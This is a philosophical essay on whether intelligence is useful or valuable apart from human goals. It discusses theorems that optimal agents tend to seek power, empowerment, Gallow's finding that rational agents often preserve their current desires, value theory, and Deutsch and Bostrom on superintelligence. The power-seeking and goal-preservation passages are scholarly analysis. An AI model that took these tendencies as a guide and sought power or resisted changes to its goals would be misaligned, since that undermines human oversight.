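The values in the table depend on the assumption that every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a result that doesn't need this assumption. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number. The agent is optimal, meaning its actions bring as much reward as possible.

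They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions. They leave out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can no longer affect. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other place and stay there has a power of 2/3. These are the first two values in the table.

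The theorem compares actions by counting the goals for which each is better. Suppose that going left leads only to a final state A, while going right lets the agent choose between final states B and C. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to A, B and C. Left is better only in the two that give A the 10. Any three different rewards produce the same count.

The proof swaps the rewards of A and B. Whenever left is better, the swap makes right better, so every assignment of rewards that favours left has a partner that favours right. At least as many assignments therefore favour right as left, and C adds more that favour right. Turner and colleagues extend this reasoning to much larger environments, provided that the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.

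In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others. If the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, most reward functions make it better to stay alive. Most of these functions are unrelated to the game's usual score or to anything a human player would want.

However, the path to more power isn't always the best one. In another of their examples, one path leads to a state from which the agent can reach three final states, and the other leads more directly to two of those three. The state on the first path has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent with random rewards does better on the more direct path in two cases out of three, because the third final state probably doesn't have the highest reward.

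The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its surroundings completely and always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks aren't like this. The assumption of optimality is especially important when asking whether intelligence is useful, because it presupposes intelligence. An agent that chooses at random gets 1/2 on average whether it can reach one outcome or nine. Having more options helps only if the agent can tell which is better and knows how to reach it.

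Turner and colleagues address this in an appendix, starting with a lottery. Some choice of ticket would win, but it would be odd to conclude that anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. They then describe an environment with five final states, two of which can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the environment, and so acts at random, gets 1/2 on average. An agent that has learned to reach the three easy states gets 3/4 on average, and one that also knows how to reach the other two gets 5/6. The environment and the physically possible actions are the same in each case, so the improvement comes only from the agent's knowledge and doesn't require a human goal.

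### Options without goals

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv at the University of Hertfordshire tried to measure control without referring to goals. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines an agent's empowerment as the largest amount of information that its actions can send to its own sensors. The idea comes from communication theory, which measures how much a sender can get across to a receiver, but here the agent is both sender and receiver. If an agent can reliably cause two situations that it can tell apart, it has one bit of empowerment. It has none if it always perceives the same result, even if it can perform a hundred actions.

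When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can distinguish. On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or move to any of four neighbouring squares has five possible next positions, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a dead end in a maze, walls block three of the moves, so the agent can only stay or go back, and its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Over two steps on the open grid, the agent can reach 13 squares, so its empowerment is about 3.70 bits.

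Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid that the agent could push. Over five steps, the agent had up to 7.79 bits of empowerment near the box if it could perceive the box's position, but only 5.93 if it couldn't, the same as on an empty grid. The agent that couldn't perceive the box could still push it, but couldn't tell that it had.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv think that animals in very different situations benefit from having options. A second paper of theirs, *Empowerment*, gives the examples of sugar around a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, each of which makes more things possible. They also see a limit like the sea squirt's. If sensing uses energy, maximising empowerment would favour the loss of eyes in an animal that lives in the dark.

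Empowerment avoids having to choose a set of goals, but it counts options that may be of no use to anyone. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent that can produce a flash and see it. This ability increases its empowerment whether or not flashing is useful. Empowerment also measures what an agent could do, not how well it chooses, so a stupid agent on an open grid has more empowerment than a clever one in a dead end. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to decide how many steps to look ahead, and that empowerment can fail to distinguish situations that offer different amounts of control over what happens along the way.

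Empowerment lets us describe what an agent can control using only its actions, senses and surroundings, without referring to human interests, but it doesn't show that intelligence is useful for nearly every goal.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Gallow's main objection to instrumental convergence is that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will probably pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also separates these claims. The claim about pursuit is the important one for predicting what a powerful machine would do. The relativity claim is about usefulness, so only the claim about usefulness is needed to refute it.

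Gallow thinks the first claim is plausible for some items on Bostrom's list, but warns that it can easily become trivial. Any ability that can be gained without giving anything up is worth having in the weak sense that it never does any harm. This is as true of dancing the Macarena as of planning. Having more options is also not always better, because choosing takes longer and other people may resent whoever has them.

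The comparison with dancing shows that "never harmful" is too low a standard, but foresight can meet a higher one. Knowing the Macarena helps with a few goals, whereas being able to compare outcomes helps with any goal for which the outcomes differ, as long as the agent can affect which outcome it gets.

To test the second claim, Gallow imagines drawing a perfectly rational agent's desires at random from all possible desires, and asks what the agent would choose. Because its desires can be about anything, including its own actions, the agent is as likely to prefer a world in which it has improved its mind as one in which it hasn't. Gallow proves that in any single choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to choose either.

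If an agent with random desires has three or more options, it can be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow finds that it will tend to choose options that leave less to chance. If an action could lead to many outcomes, their good and bad points tend to average out, so the action is seldom the best or the worst available. Improving its own mind may leave a lot to chance, because the agent can't predict what it will choose afterwards. This is a reason to think the agent would be slightly less likely to improve its mind.

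He finds two other tendencies when an agent makes a series of choices. It will often preserve its current desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires this. It will also tend to choose actions that allow more choices later. In his example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. The agent takes today's prize only if that prize is better than all the others. With ten prizes whose values are random, this happens one time in ten, so the agent will usually wait.

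This is the same principle as in the table, and it depends on the agent choosing well later. If the agent were going to pick one of the remaining prizes at random, its desires would be as likely to favour taking today's prize as waiting. Gallow's example therefore supports the idea that being able to choose well is useful, even though he finds no general tendency to seek cognitive enhancement.

Whether agents would tend to want enhancement seems to depend on what it does. If it gives an agent nine outcomes to choose from instead of one, the reasoning about prizes suggests that most agents would want it. If its effects are unpredictable, the tendency to avoid leaving things to chance counts against it. Gallow is surely right that we can't settle this without knowing what decision the agent faces. But his objection doesn't undermine the more modest claim that an agent with intelligence can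 use it for many different goals, even if agents without it wouldn't always try to get it.

### Which goals count as most?

All these arguments rely on some way of weighting goals, just as Legg and Hutter's measure relies on a choice of weights for environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the power of a state depends on the distribution of rewards. If the only possible goal is to sit in a dead end, the dead end has as much power as any state could.

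The figures in the table also depend on the distribution. Suppose one outcome in a hundred satisfies the agent completely and the rest are worthless to it. An agent with one outcome available then succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and an agent with nine succeeds about 8.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁹). The absolute gain is much smaller than the 0.4 in the table, but the agent is over eight times as likely to succeed, and the ninth outcome helps nearly as much as the second. If instead 99 outcomes in a hundred are satisfactory, eight extra outcomes can add no more than one percentage point. Intelligence therefore adds little for very easy goals, but it can multiply the chance of achieving hard but possible ones.

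Counting goals by swapping rewards avoids assuming such numbers, but it gives every arrangement of the rewards the same weight. Turner and colleagues accept that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice. The count also depends on what we treat as a separate state. In the example with A, B and C, suppose A is a room with two chairs and an agent could care which one it sits in. Going left then also leads to two final states, so the count is tied.

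Empowerment has a version of this problem. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It doesn't if we consider only which page is visible, but it does if we include what the agent feels in its hands. They count two outcomes as different only if the agent can sense the difference. The number of options therefore depends on the agent, which doesn't have to be human.

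It is also somewhat unclear what it means to help with a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Bostrom writes of increasing the chances that a goal will be realised, which suits a goal that an agent either achieves or doesn't. It is less suitable for a goal like collecting paperclips, where more is always better. The table's values describe that kind of goal more naturally.

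Because of these difficulties, no one can give a neutral figure for how useful intelligence is, or for the proportion of goals it serves. But if an agent can compare its options correctly without using up time or resources, and doesn't mind comparing them, being able to reach one more outcome can't make it worse off. The exceptions are cases like the paperclip predictor's, in which other minds respond to what the agent knows or can do. Otherwise, the agent is better off whenever the extra outcome suits its goal better than the rest. This is true for each goal separately, so it doesn't depend on how we count goals.

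### Can we separate intelligence from a living thing's goals?

Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, objects to the orthogonality thesis, arguing that an organism's intelligence isn't independent of its goals. People can set themselves goals that have little to do with biology, but he thinks philosophers have exaggerated this relative freedom into an ideal of a mind that could want anything. He argues that the only true agents we know are organisms, which produce and maintain themselves. For such an agent, he thinks, the only final goal is its own existence, whereas Bostrom treats self-preservation as a means to other goals.

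He adds that a machine that doesn't maintain itself has no goals of its own. It follows its programmers' instructions and has no reason to protect itself unless they tell it to. If he is right, a computer that calculates pi isn't an example of intelligence serving a nonhuman goal, because the goal belongs to the people who programmed it.

Existence seems too narrow to be every organism's only final goal. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and some people knowingly give up their lives for others. Bruiger allows that people sometimes act against what he considers their final goal, but if they can, it is hard to see why it must be their only final goal. His claim about machines is also controversial, since it depends on whether an agent has to maintain itself to want anything.

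Even if Bruiger were right about both, the relativity claim would not follow. Every living thing would have a final goal that doesn't depend on human purposes, and anything that helped it survive would be useful to it. There would be far fewer kinds of goal than Bostrom imagines, but most would still not be human.

Bruiger's more damaging point is that organisms' performance depends on their senses and on specific adaptations to their environment. Animals are good at foreseeing the outcomes that matter to them, whereas the table treats foresight as if an agent could apply it to any outcome. An owl can anticipate where a vole will run, but this would be little help if the owl wanted to grow moss. Most of what it knows would be irrelevant, and its eyes, ears and talons would be poorly suited to the task.

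An ability to learn could carry over to new goals better than knowledge does. The owl might discover that moss does well in damp shade, provided that it could perceive the difference, lived long enough and could move the moss. Mery and Kawecki's flies, which could learn to avoid either jelly, are a modest real example, but they were still learning about food, with senses that had evolved for finding it. The evidence from animals therefore suggests that intelligence is useful across the goals that a creature's body and senses allow it to pursue, a much smaller set than the goals Bostrom and Gallow consider.

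## Is intelligence worth anything apart from its uses?

Some philosophers think understanding has final value, meaning it would be worth having even if nobody could do anything with it. The relativity claim concerns only what intelligence is useful for, so it can't rule this out by itself. But a sceptic can add that people prize understanding only because they are human, or because it feels good. Even if understanding has final value, intelligence might be only a way to get it.

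### Contemplation and the two worlds

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes aims that are products from aims that are activities. A shipbuilder aims at a ship, and he thinks that in such cases the product is better than the work. In Book 10, he argues that the best activity is contemplation, which for him means thinking about truths one already grasps. Practical activities produce something further, but "nothing arises from it apart from the contemplating", so anyone who loves contemplation loves it for its own sake. Contemplation also requires little from other people. A just person needs someone to treat justly, whereas a wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with colleagues.

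The fact that contemplation produces nothing further and can be done alone doesn't establish that it is valuable, because the same is true of humming and playing patience. Aristotle relies mainly on another claim, that reason is the best part of a person and perhaps even divine, so the best life exercises it. A reader who doesn't already rank reason so highly has little cause to accept his conclusion.

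In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross imagined two worlds with the same amounts of virtue and pleasure, with virtuous people enjoying the pleasure to the same extent in both. In one of them, people understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that this world was better. Since the worlds are otherwise equal, the extra value must come from the knowledge. This relies on readers sharing Ross's reaction, and he has no further argument for someone who thinks the two worlds are equally good.

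### Why the laws of motion are worth more than a lawn

The philosopher Thomas Hurka is a perfectionist, meaning that he thinks some things, including knowledge and achievement, make a life better apart from any pleasure or desire. One objection is that if all knowledge had final value, memorising a telephone directory would seem to improve one's life. Hurka met this objection at a job interview at Harvard, where someone asked whether it was good in itself to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. He gives a fuller answer in his Uehiro lectures at Oxford (Hurka 2024).

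Hurka counts a justified true belief as knowledge only if the facts help explain why it is justified. Suppose a man looks at a clock at three and believes the time it shows, but the clock stopped at three yesterday. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but the actual time has nothing to do with that reason. Hurka thinks truth and justification each have some value, and more when the facts help explain the justification.

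The value of a piece of knowledge depends on its generality, which Hurka measures in two ways. A truth has more intrinsic generality if it covers more objects, times and places. The laws of motion apply everywhere, whereas a count of the blades of grass on a lawn concerns one lawn on one day. A truth's relative generality for a person increases with the number of other truths that person has used it to explain. A pupil who can only recite the laws of motion therefore has less valuable knowledge than one who has used them to explain pendulums, tides and planetary orbits.

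One of Hurka's reasons for valuing generality is that knowledge matches a mind to the world, and knowing a general truth matches it to more of the world. But he doesn't think value rises in proportion to the number of things covered, because a law of physics would then be worth absurdly more than any particular fact. Each increase in generality must add less value than the one before, up to some limit.

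He gives trivial knowledge a tiny value instead of none. If a truth needed 10 points of significance to count at all, a million truths with 9.9 points each would be worth less than a single truth with 10, which he finds implausible. So knowing the number of grains of sand has some value, but hardly ever enough to justify the time spent counting them.

Counting truths is also difficult, because someone who knows that it is raining also knows that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. Hurka therefore sorts truths into kinds and gives little or no credit for further truths of the same kind. He concedes that the kinds aren't found in nature, and that any way of sorting truths reflects a judgement about what variety is worth having. Legg and Hutter had a similar problem in choosing weights for environments. Hurka thinks such a judgement can be correct,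 but he can't use his measure to prove that to someone who disagrees.

### The hedonist's explanation

Hedonists think that only pleasant experience has final value. On their view, knowledge is good when it gives someone the pleasure of understanding, or when it leads to something else that makes life more pleasant, such as a vaccine.

Hedonists can explain Ross's result without accepting his conclusion. In ordinary life, more knowledge might always turn out to be useful, and people may find it hard to ignore this even when asked to in a thought experiment. Hedonists can also explain why general truths seem more valuable than trivia. The laws of motion help engineers build bridges, and most people find them more interesting than a count of blades of grass. A hedonist would therefore expect much the same ranking as Hurka's.

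Comparing two lives with equal pleasure but unequal knowledge is more informative. Imagine two astronomers, Mina and Petra, who have exactly the same experiences, including the same delight in their discoveries. Mina studies the real sky, while Petra studies a prankster's projection and never finds out that her theories are false. Hedonists must say that Petra's life is as good for her as Mina's is for Mina. Many people would much rather be Mina, which suggests that they value knowing the truth as well as the feeling of knowing it. A hedonist can reply that these people can't help imagining Petra's humiliation if she discovered the prank, even though she never does.

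Hedonists also have to accept that an ideal life could consist entirely of mindless pleasure. Hurka (2019) doubts that adding knowledge to a list of goods fully solves this problem. If the scores for each good are added together, a life of mindless pleasure that scores 100 for pleasure and 0 for knowledge still beats one that scores 50 for pleasure and 40 for knowledge. With other numbers, impressive knowledge could make up for having no pleasure at all, which also seems wrong. Anyone who thinks there are several goods therefore needs to say how they combine. This complicates Ross's position but doesn't give hedonists an advantage, because the appeal of hedonism also depends on a reaction, that pleasure is obviously good.

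### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argues against realists, who believe that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's desires, feelings and judgements about value. Natural selection has strongly influenced those attitudes. An animal drawn towards danger would soon die, while one drawn to feed its young would leave descendants. People would have reached very different considered judgements if they had inherited the inclinations of lions or ants.

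Street argues that realists must say whether evolution's influence on our values has anything to do with the independent truths about value. If it doesn't, trusting our values is like sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course. We might arrive, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street thinks careful reflection wouldn't solve this problem, because we can assess a value only by using other values, which evolution has also influenced.

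Realists can instead claim that our ancestors survived because they could recognise what was truly good. Street thinks this is bad science. Noticing a fire can save an animal's life, but it is unclear how noticing an independent truth about value would. She calls her simpler explanation the adaptive link account. People who judge that they should feed their children are more likely to feed them, which helps the children survive whether or not the judgement is true. The account also explains why people tend to favour their own group, even though many of them reject this tendency on reflection.

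Her examples are mostly about survival, family and favours, but the argument can extend to curiosity. Rawls's (1999) Aristotelian Principle, in *A Theory of Justice*, is that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and more so when the activity is more complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts will usually prefer chess. Rawls connects the principle with Aristotle's remark that people desire to know, and suggests that natural selection favoured creatures like this. An animal that explores for fun, for instance, may already know where the water is when a drought comes, and it would benefit even if exploring had no final value.

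A hedonist who uses this argument against Ross must face it too. Street applies it to pleasure, which she describes as a sensation that a creature is inclined to prolong or seek out. If a creature could have the sensation without that inclination, it would be hard to see why the sensation was good. If the inclination is essential to pleasure, then the goodness of pleasure depends on an attitude.

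### Can realists answer her?

Realists might say that the ability to recognise value, like the ability to do astrophysics, is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other reasons. Street replies that astrophysics extends a more basic ability to work out what is happening in one's surroundings, which helped people survive. Realists would need to identify an ability that was equally useful for survival and already concerned with independent value. They could suggest reasoning in general, but astronomers can check their reasoning by observing an eclipse, and there is no comparable check on whether contemplation is good.

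In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the idea that evolution helped people track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it fail. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can answer Street whether a particular claim about value is true or false. We can try the same reasoning on understanding. If understanding is good for its own sake, evolution has made people curious about something worth pursuing, even though selection didn't favour curiosity for that reason. If it isn't, people who prize it for its own sake are mistaken, and a realist should admit that. This reasoning is consistent, but it doesn't tell us whether understanding is good for its own sake.

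*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard University course handout, sets out another common reply, that the argument proves too much. Evolution also influenced what people count as a good reason to believe something. If evolutionary influence refutes realism about value, it should refute realism about evidence too, and it is hard to accept that fossils support the theory of evolution only because of our attitudes. Street thinks her argument probably extends to reasons for belief, though she doesn't pursue this in her paper.

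Realists can therefore keep their view, but Street has made it hard to treat a strong feeling that understanding is good as evidence that it would be good regardless of what anyone felt.

### From knowledge to intelligence

Even if realists are right and knowledge has final value, intelligence might be valuable only as a means of gaining it. A telescope also helps people gain knowledge, and nobody thinks a telescope is valuable for its own sake. A student who reads a proof and fully understands it may know as much as the mathematician who discovered it, despite needing much less ingenuity.

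Aristotle's view gives the intellect a larger role, because contemplation exercises it. But he thought people who know spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still inquiring, and intelligence tests mainly measure how well people find answers they don't yet have. His argument therefore gives more support to the value of understanding than to the value of solving problems.

On Hurka's account, an achievement is a successful pursuit in which the person's competence helps explain the success. A mathematician who works out a proof has achieved something that a lucky guesser hasn't, and her intelligence is part of the achievement, as a dancer's skill is part of the dance. Hurka also gives some value to competent pursuit that fails. Success matters too, and von Kriegstein (2024) argues that one form of perfectionism can't explain why knowledge and achievement are good because it is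 too insensitive to the difference between success and failure.

Petra, who studies the false sky, exercises her intellect as much as Mina does. If Petra's life seems better than one spent in an equally pleasant daze, that is a reason to think reasoning has some final value even when it leads to false conclusions. If her life also seems worse than Mina's, that is a reason to think truth matters too. Together, these judgements seem to me at least as plausible as hedonism, though they are open to Street's challenge.

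None of this gives final value to intelligence that nobody uses. Greater intelligence also does not always make an achievement greater. Tying a shoelace is an achievement for a small child but hardly for an adult, and doing calculus might be little achievement for a mind that found it just as easy.

### The man who counts grass

Rawls describes a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life that would be rational for that person. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic fear of company. But if the man really enjoys nothing else and can't change, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him.

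On this account, the man's intelligence is only a means of earning money so that he can get back to the lawn. The Aristotelian Principle is true of most people, though not of him, so a good plan for them includes demanding activities they enjoy for their own sake. Even for them, the value of using their intellect depends on what they are like.

Hurka's theory gives a different result. The number of blades is trivial knowledge, and counting them one by one is a trivial achievement. But the mathematics may be a considerable achievement, and the hours the man spends on it may be his most valuable, even though he regards it as a chore and cares only about the fee.

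Suppose a man who counts blades of grass invents an ingenious way to estimate their number from a few small samples. The result is still trivial, but producing it now takes skill. Trapping a wooden king in chess matters no more than counting grass, yet people admire a brilliant game, which suggests that such skill can be valuable. A hedonist can say that only the enjoyment of the players and spectators matters. A perfectionist can say that the thinking is good too, and that the game would be less good if the players chose their moves at random and won by luck. Both views are compatible with the aim being pointless.

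### Good for humans, or good and recognised by humans?

People need to eat vitamin C because their bodies can't make it. Most mammals, including dogs, make their own, so vitamin C in food is good for humans in a way that it isn't for dogs. By contrast, the fact that there are infinitely many primes isn't about humans. Humans may be the only animals on Earth that know it, but another species could discover it too.

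To argue that final value is relative, as usefulness is, a sceptic has to show that understanding, like vitamin C, is good only for beings with certain needs. Showing that only humans recognise its value isn't enough. One series of Gifford Lectures, given at Scottish universities, supports the sceptic by arguing that meeting the needs of human nature is part of what "good" means. But other beings could have their own natures and needs, and it would be odd to say that nothing could be good for them.

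Philosophers who value knowledge for its own sake don't generally restrict its value to humans. Aristotle, for example, thought that the gods contemplate. Hurka values knowledge partly because grasping general truths uses powers that are "distinctive of us", but those powers would be no less valuable if Martians turned out to have them too. His other reason, that knowledge matches a mind to the world, applies just as well to a Martian mind.

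Whether intelligence is objectively valuable in this sense depends on what makes anything good and on which things are good. Error theorists, such as the philosopher J. L. Mackie, think all claims about objective value are false. Street favours antirealism, the view that value depends on the attitudes of whoever does the valuing. On one version, constructivism, a person's reasons depend on which of their judgements would survive being tested against the rest.

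| View | What makes something good | Does using intelligence have final value? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism that counts intellectual activity as a good | Facts independent of anyone's attitudes | Yes, for any being capable of it |
| Realism that counts only knowledge as an intellectual good | Facts independent of anyone's attitudes | No, it is a means to knowledge |
| Realist hedonism | The pleasantness of an experience | No, though it can bring pleasure |
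| Perfectionism based on human nature | Developing what is essential to humans | Yes for humans, with other beings left open |
| Constructivism | The valuer's own attitudes, after reflection | Yes for valuers whose attitudes support it |
| Error theory | Nothing | No |

Only the first of these views makes intelligence objectively valuable for its own sake, but none of the others implies that it is valuable only for humans. Street thinks that value began when living things began to value things, and she finds simple forms of valuing in chimpanzees and even birds. On a constructivist view, if a Martian valued understanding for its own sake and still did so after reflection, understanding would be good for the Martian even if there were no humans. An error theorist, who denies that anything has final value, can still agree that planning helps a spider reach its prey.

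## Would a more capable mind only do the same things faster?

Even if intelligence is useful to spiders, guppies and perhaps Martians, it is unclear what more of it would add. A mind far more capable than a human one might do things that no person could, or it might do the same things people do, only faster. The physicist David Deutsch, who helped found quantum computing, thinks that people are already capable of every type of thinking, so another mind could outdo them only in speed and memory.

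### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch explains his reasons in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, beginning with hardware. A brain, like a universal Turing machine, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Someone with a pencil and a lot of patience could carry out Turing's adding table, or the rules of a chess program, one step at a time. So no machine can run a program that a brain can't run in principle. Another machine may finish sooner or have room for a longer program, but Deutsch thinks every hardware limit is a limit on speed or memory.

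The limits on human speed and memory are severe. Deutsch gives the example of the travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. He says there are many such problems that people couldn't solve in the age of the universe. But people can get more speed and memory from outside their brains. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to speed up their own thinking.

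The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch replies that if the problem is only speed and memory, computers will solve it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He recalls Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes the passage.

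Deutsch argues that even if some kinds of thinking need a special part of the brain, surgeons could in principle fit a substitute to a person born without it. One part might be essential for falling in love, say, or for mathematical insight, and an alien might have a part that humans lack. But any such part, he says, affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out the same signals and released the same chemicals would do the same job.

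The other half of Deutsch's argument concerns software. A laptop that could run a chess program can't play chess until somebody installs one, and a brain might similarly lack a program it could run. Deutsch thinks people already have the program that matters, the ability to create explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. *The Beginning of Infinity* contrasts this with evolution. Every intermediate stage in the evolution of a wing had to keep an animal alive, whereas a scientist can get from one good theory to the next through ideas that don't work. He therefore expects no limit to the explanations people can reach, and rejects cognitive closure, the idea that the human mind is built in a way that prevents it from grasping certain truths.

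Deutsch's argument depends mostly on its claim about software. He thinks even an ape's brain could run a human intellect if someone changed its neurons in enough detail. If he is right, apes fail at physics because of their program rather than their hardware. But then another mind might be ahead of people because it has a better program, even if brains are universal. Deutsch rules this out by treating the ability to create explanations as all or nothing, which is a bold conjecture about a program that nobody has yet written down.

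Patel challenges the conjecture with the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle, without having seen any other cat do this. The cat seems to have guessed how doors work and tested the guess, so it may have a limited form of creativity. If so, perhaps human creativity is limited too. Deutsch replies that the cat runs a very sophisticated inherited program. A wolf chasing a rabbit also dodges trees in a pattern it has never seen before, but Deutsch doesn't count this as creative, because another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances.

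This test is too strict for Deutsch's purposes. If a human brain is a computer, a second brain with the same program, memories and surroundings would also do the same thing. His better evidence is that, as far as anyone knows, cats can't tell stories or explain anything. This shows a large gap between cats and people, but it doesn't rule out another gap between people and a more capable mind.

### People who can't read a driving licence

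Patel's main objection concerns differences between people. He says that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level on the National Adult Literacy Survey, and so can't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence or adding up a bank deposit slip. If people can explain anything, these people should be able to explain quantum computing. Patel doubts that they could, and doubts even more that they could have invented it.

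Deutsch accepts that brain damage can leave a person unable to do what an ape can do, but he insists that a problem affecting 24 per cent of a population must be due to software. He compares it to learning a language. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to put in the work, though nothing about his brain prevents him. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate to a very alien place and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. In his view, someone who can't read a driving licence in effect belongs to another culture and would have to learn much more than the vocabulary of physics, including the habit of thinking logically.

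Patel asks why people would choose to do badly on tests and then also choose jobs with lower pay. He adds that the IQs of identical twins adopted by different families correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that something inborn makes a large difference. Deutsch suggests that twins may share some feature that leads adults to treat them alike, perhaps without the adults noticing. Such a feature is possible, but it could be almost anything, so the suggestion does poorly by Deutsch's own standard that a good explanation is hard to vary without spoiling it.

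Deutsch may not need it, because his argument already allows for differences in speed and memory. Suppose one student takes four years to learn quantum computing, and another learns in the same way at a twentieth of the speed. The second needs 80 years and will probably die before finishing. Both can learn the same things in principle, so the twin studies and the literacy survey don't refute Deutsch. But they do raise doubts about whether what a person could learn in principle tells us much about what that person will ever do. No existing device could make the slower student learn 20 times faster.

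### Three ways to be better at thinking

Bostrom, who argued that planning is useful for most goals, separates speed from other improvements in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, lists three forms a superhuman mind could take.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. The outside world would seem almost frozen to it, so it might prefer a very small body or a virtual one.

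A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best at tasks that its members can divide up and do at the same time, and adding members or organising them better improves it. Ten people can proofread ten chapters in about the time one person takes to proofread one. But ten people searching the internet for one fact would find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time.

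A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice. Bostrom compares the gap between it and us to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, an entry in an online reference work, require such a mind to be at least as fast as a typical human one. The reading group's summary requires only that it can do what people can't, even if it is no better at what they can do.

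The reading group's summary suggests that a single mind of comparable speed can probably do anything a collective can, at least as well. A group may have an advantage if its members have different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could also try various approaches in turn. Adding minds may not achieve much by itself. One member says he compared lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames the way science is organised. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries, and one recalls that the first experiments on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, were far simpler than later ones. The figures are informal, and both explanations fit them.

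Bostrom also distinguishes direct reach from indirect reach. Direct reach covers the tasks a mind can do as it is, and it differs among the three forms. Indirect reach includes whatever a mind could do after building another kind of mind. Since each form could eventually build the others, all three have the same indirect reach. A fast mind, for example, could spend its 32-second years researching better minds.

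The distinction between direct and indirect reach removes much of the apparent conflict between Deutsch and Bostrom. Deutsch's claim that people have the same range as any other mind resembles a claim about indirect reach, because it allows for people building whatever they lack. Bostrom's quality superintelligence has greater direct reach than people do, so both claims could be true. But Deutsch also thinks that people who use a faster computer are still doing the thinking themselves. That is a more natural description of someone using a pencil than of someone who builds a better mathematician and asks it for the answer.

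### Sixteen cities or thirty

The travelling-salesman problem shows how speed and method compare. From a fixed starting city, a round trip through *n* cities can visit the others in (*n* − 1)! orders, which is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. This counts each trip twice, once in each direction, so there are (*n* − 1)!/2 different trips. Four cities have 3 trips, ten have 181,440 and sixteen have about 654 billion.

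Suppose a machine has 10¹² steps available and can check one trip per step. It can handle 16 cities but not 17, which have about 10¹³ trips. A machine a million times faster can take 10¹⁸ steps in the same time, but it can handle only 20 cities because each new city multiplies the work so much.

In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that avoids most of this work. Suppose a salesman has travelled from London to Hull, visiting Leeds and York on the way in either order. Both orders leave him with the same cities to visit, so the rest of the trip can be the same. If going to Leeds first was longer, no trip that begins that way can be the shortest, and he can rule out all those trips at once.

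The method applies this reasoning to every set of cities, starting with the smallest. For each city in a set, it records the length of the shortest route that visits the whole set and ends in that city. It finds this length by comparing the cities that could come just before the last one, using lengths it has already recorded. There are about 2ⁿ sets, each with up to *n* final cities, and up to *n* cities to compare for each final city, which makes about *n*²·2ⁿ steps. For 30 cities, that is 9.7 × 10¹¹ steps, just within the slow machine's limit.

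| Method | Cities with 10¹² steps | Cities with 10¹⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every trip | 16 | 20 |
| Held–Karp | 30 | 48 |

So the slow machine with the better method easily beats the fast machine without it. At a billion steps per second, the slow one would solve the problem for 30 cities in about 16 minutes. The fast one, checking every trip, would need about 140 million years. However, the better method has to store billions of entries, while checking every trip needs hardly any memory.

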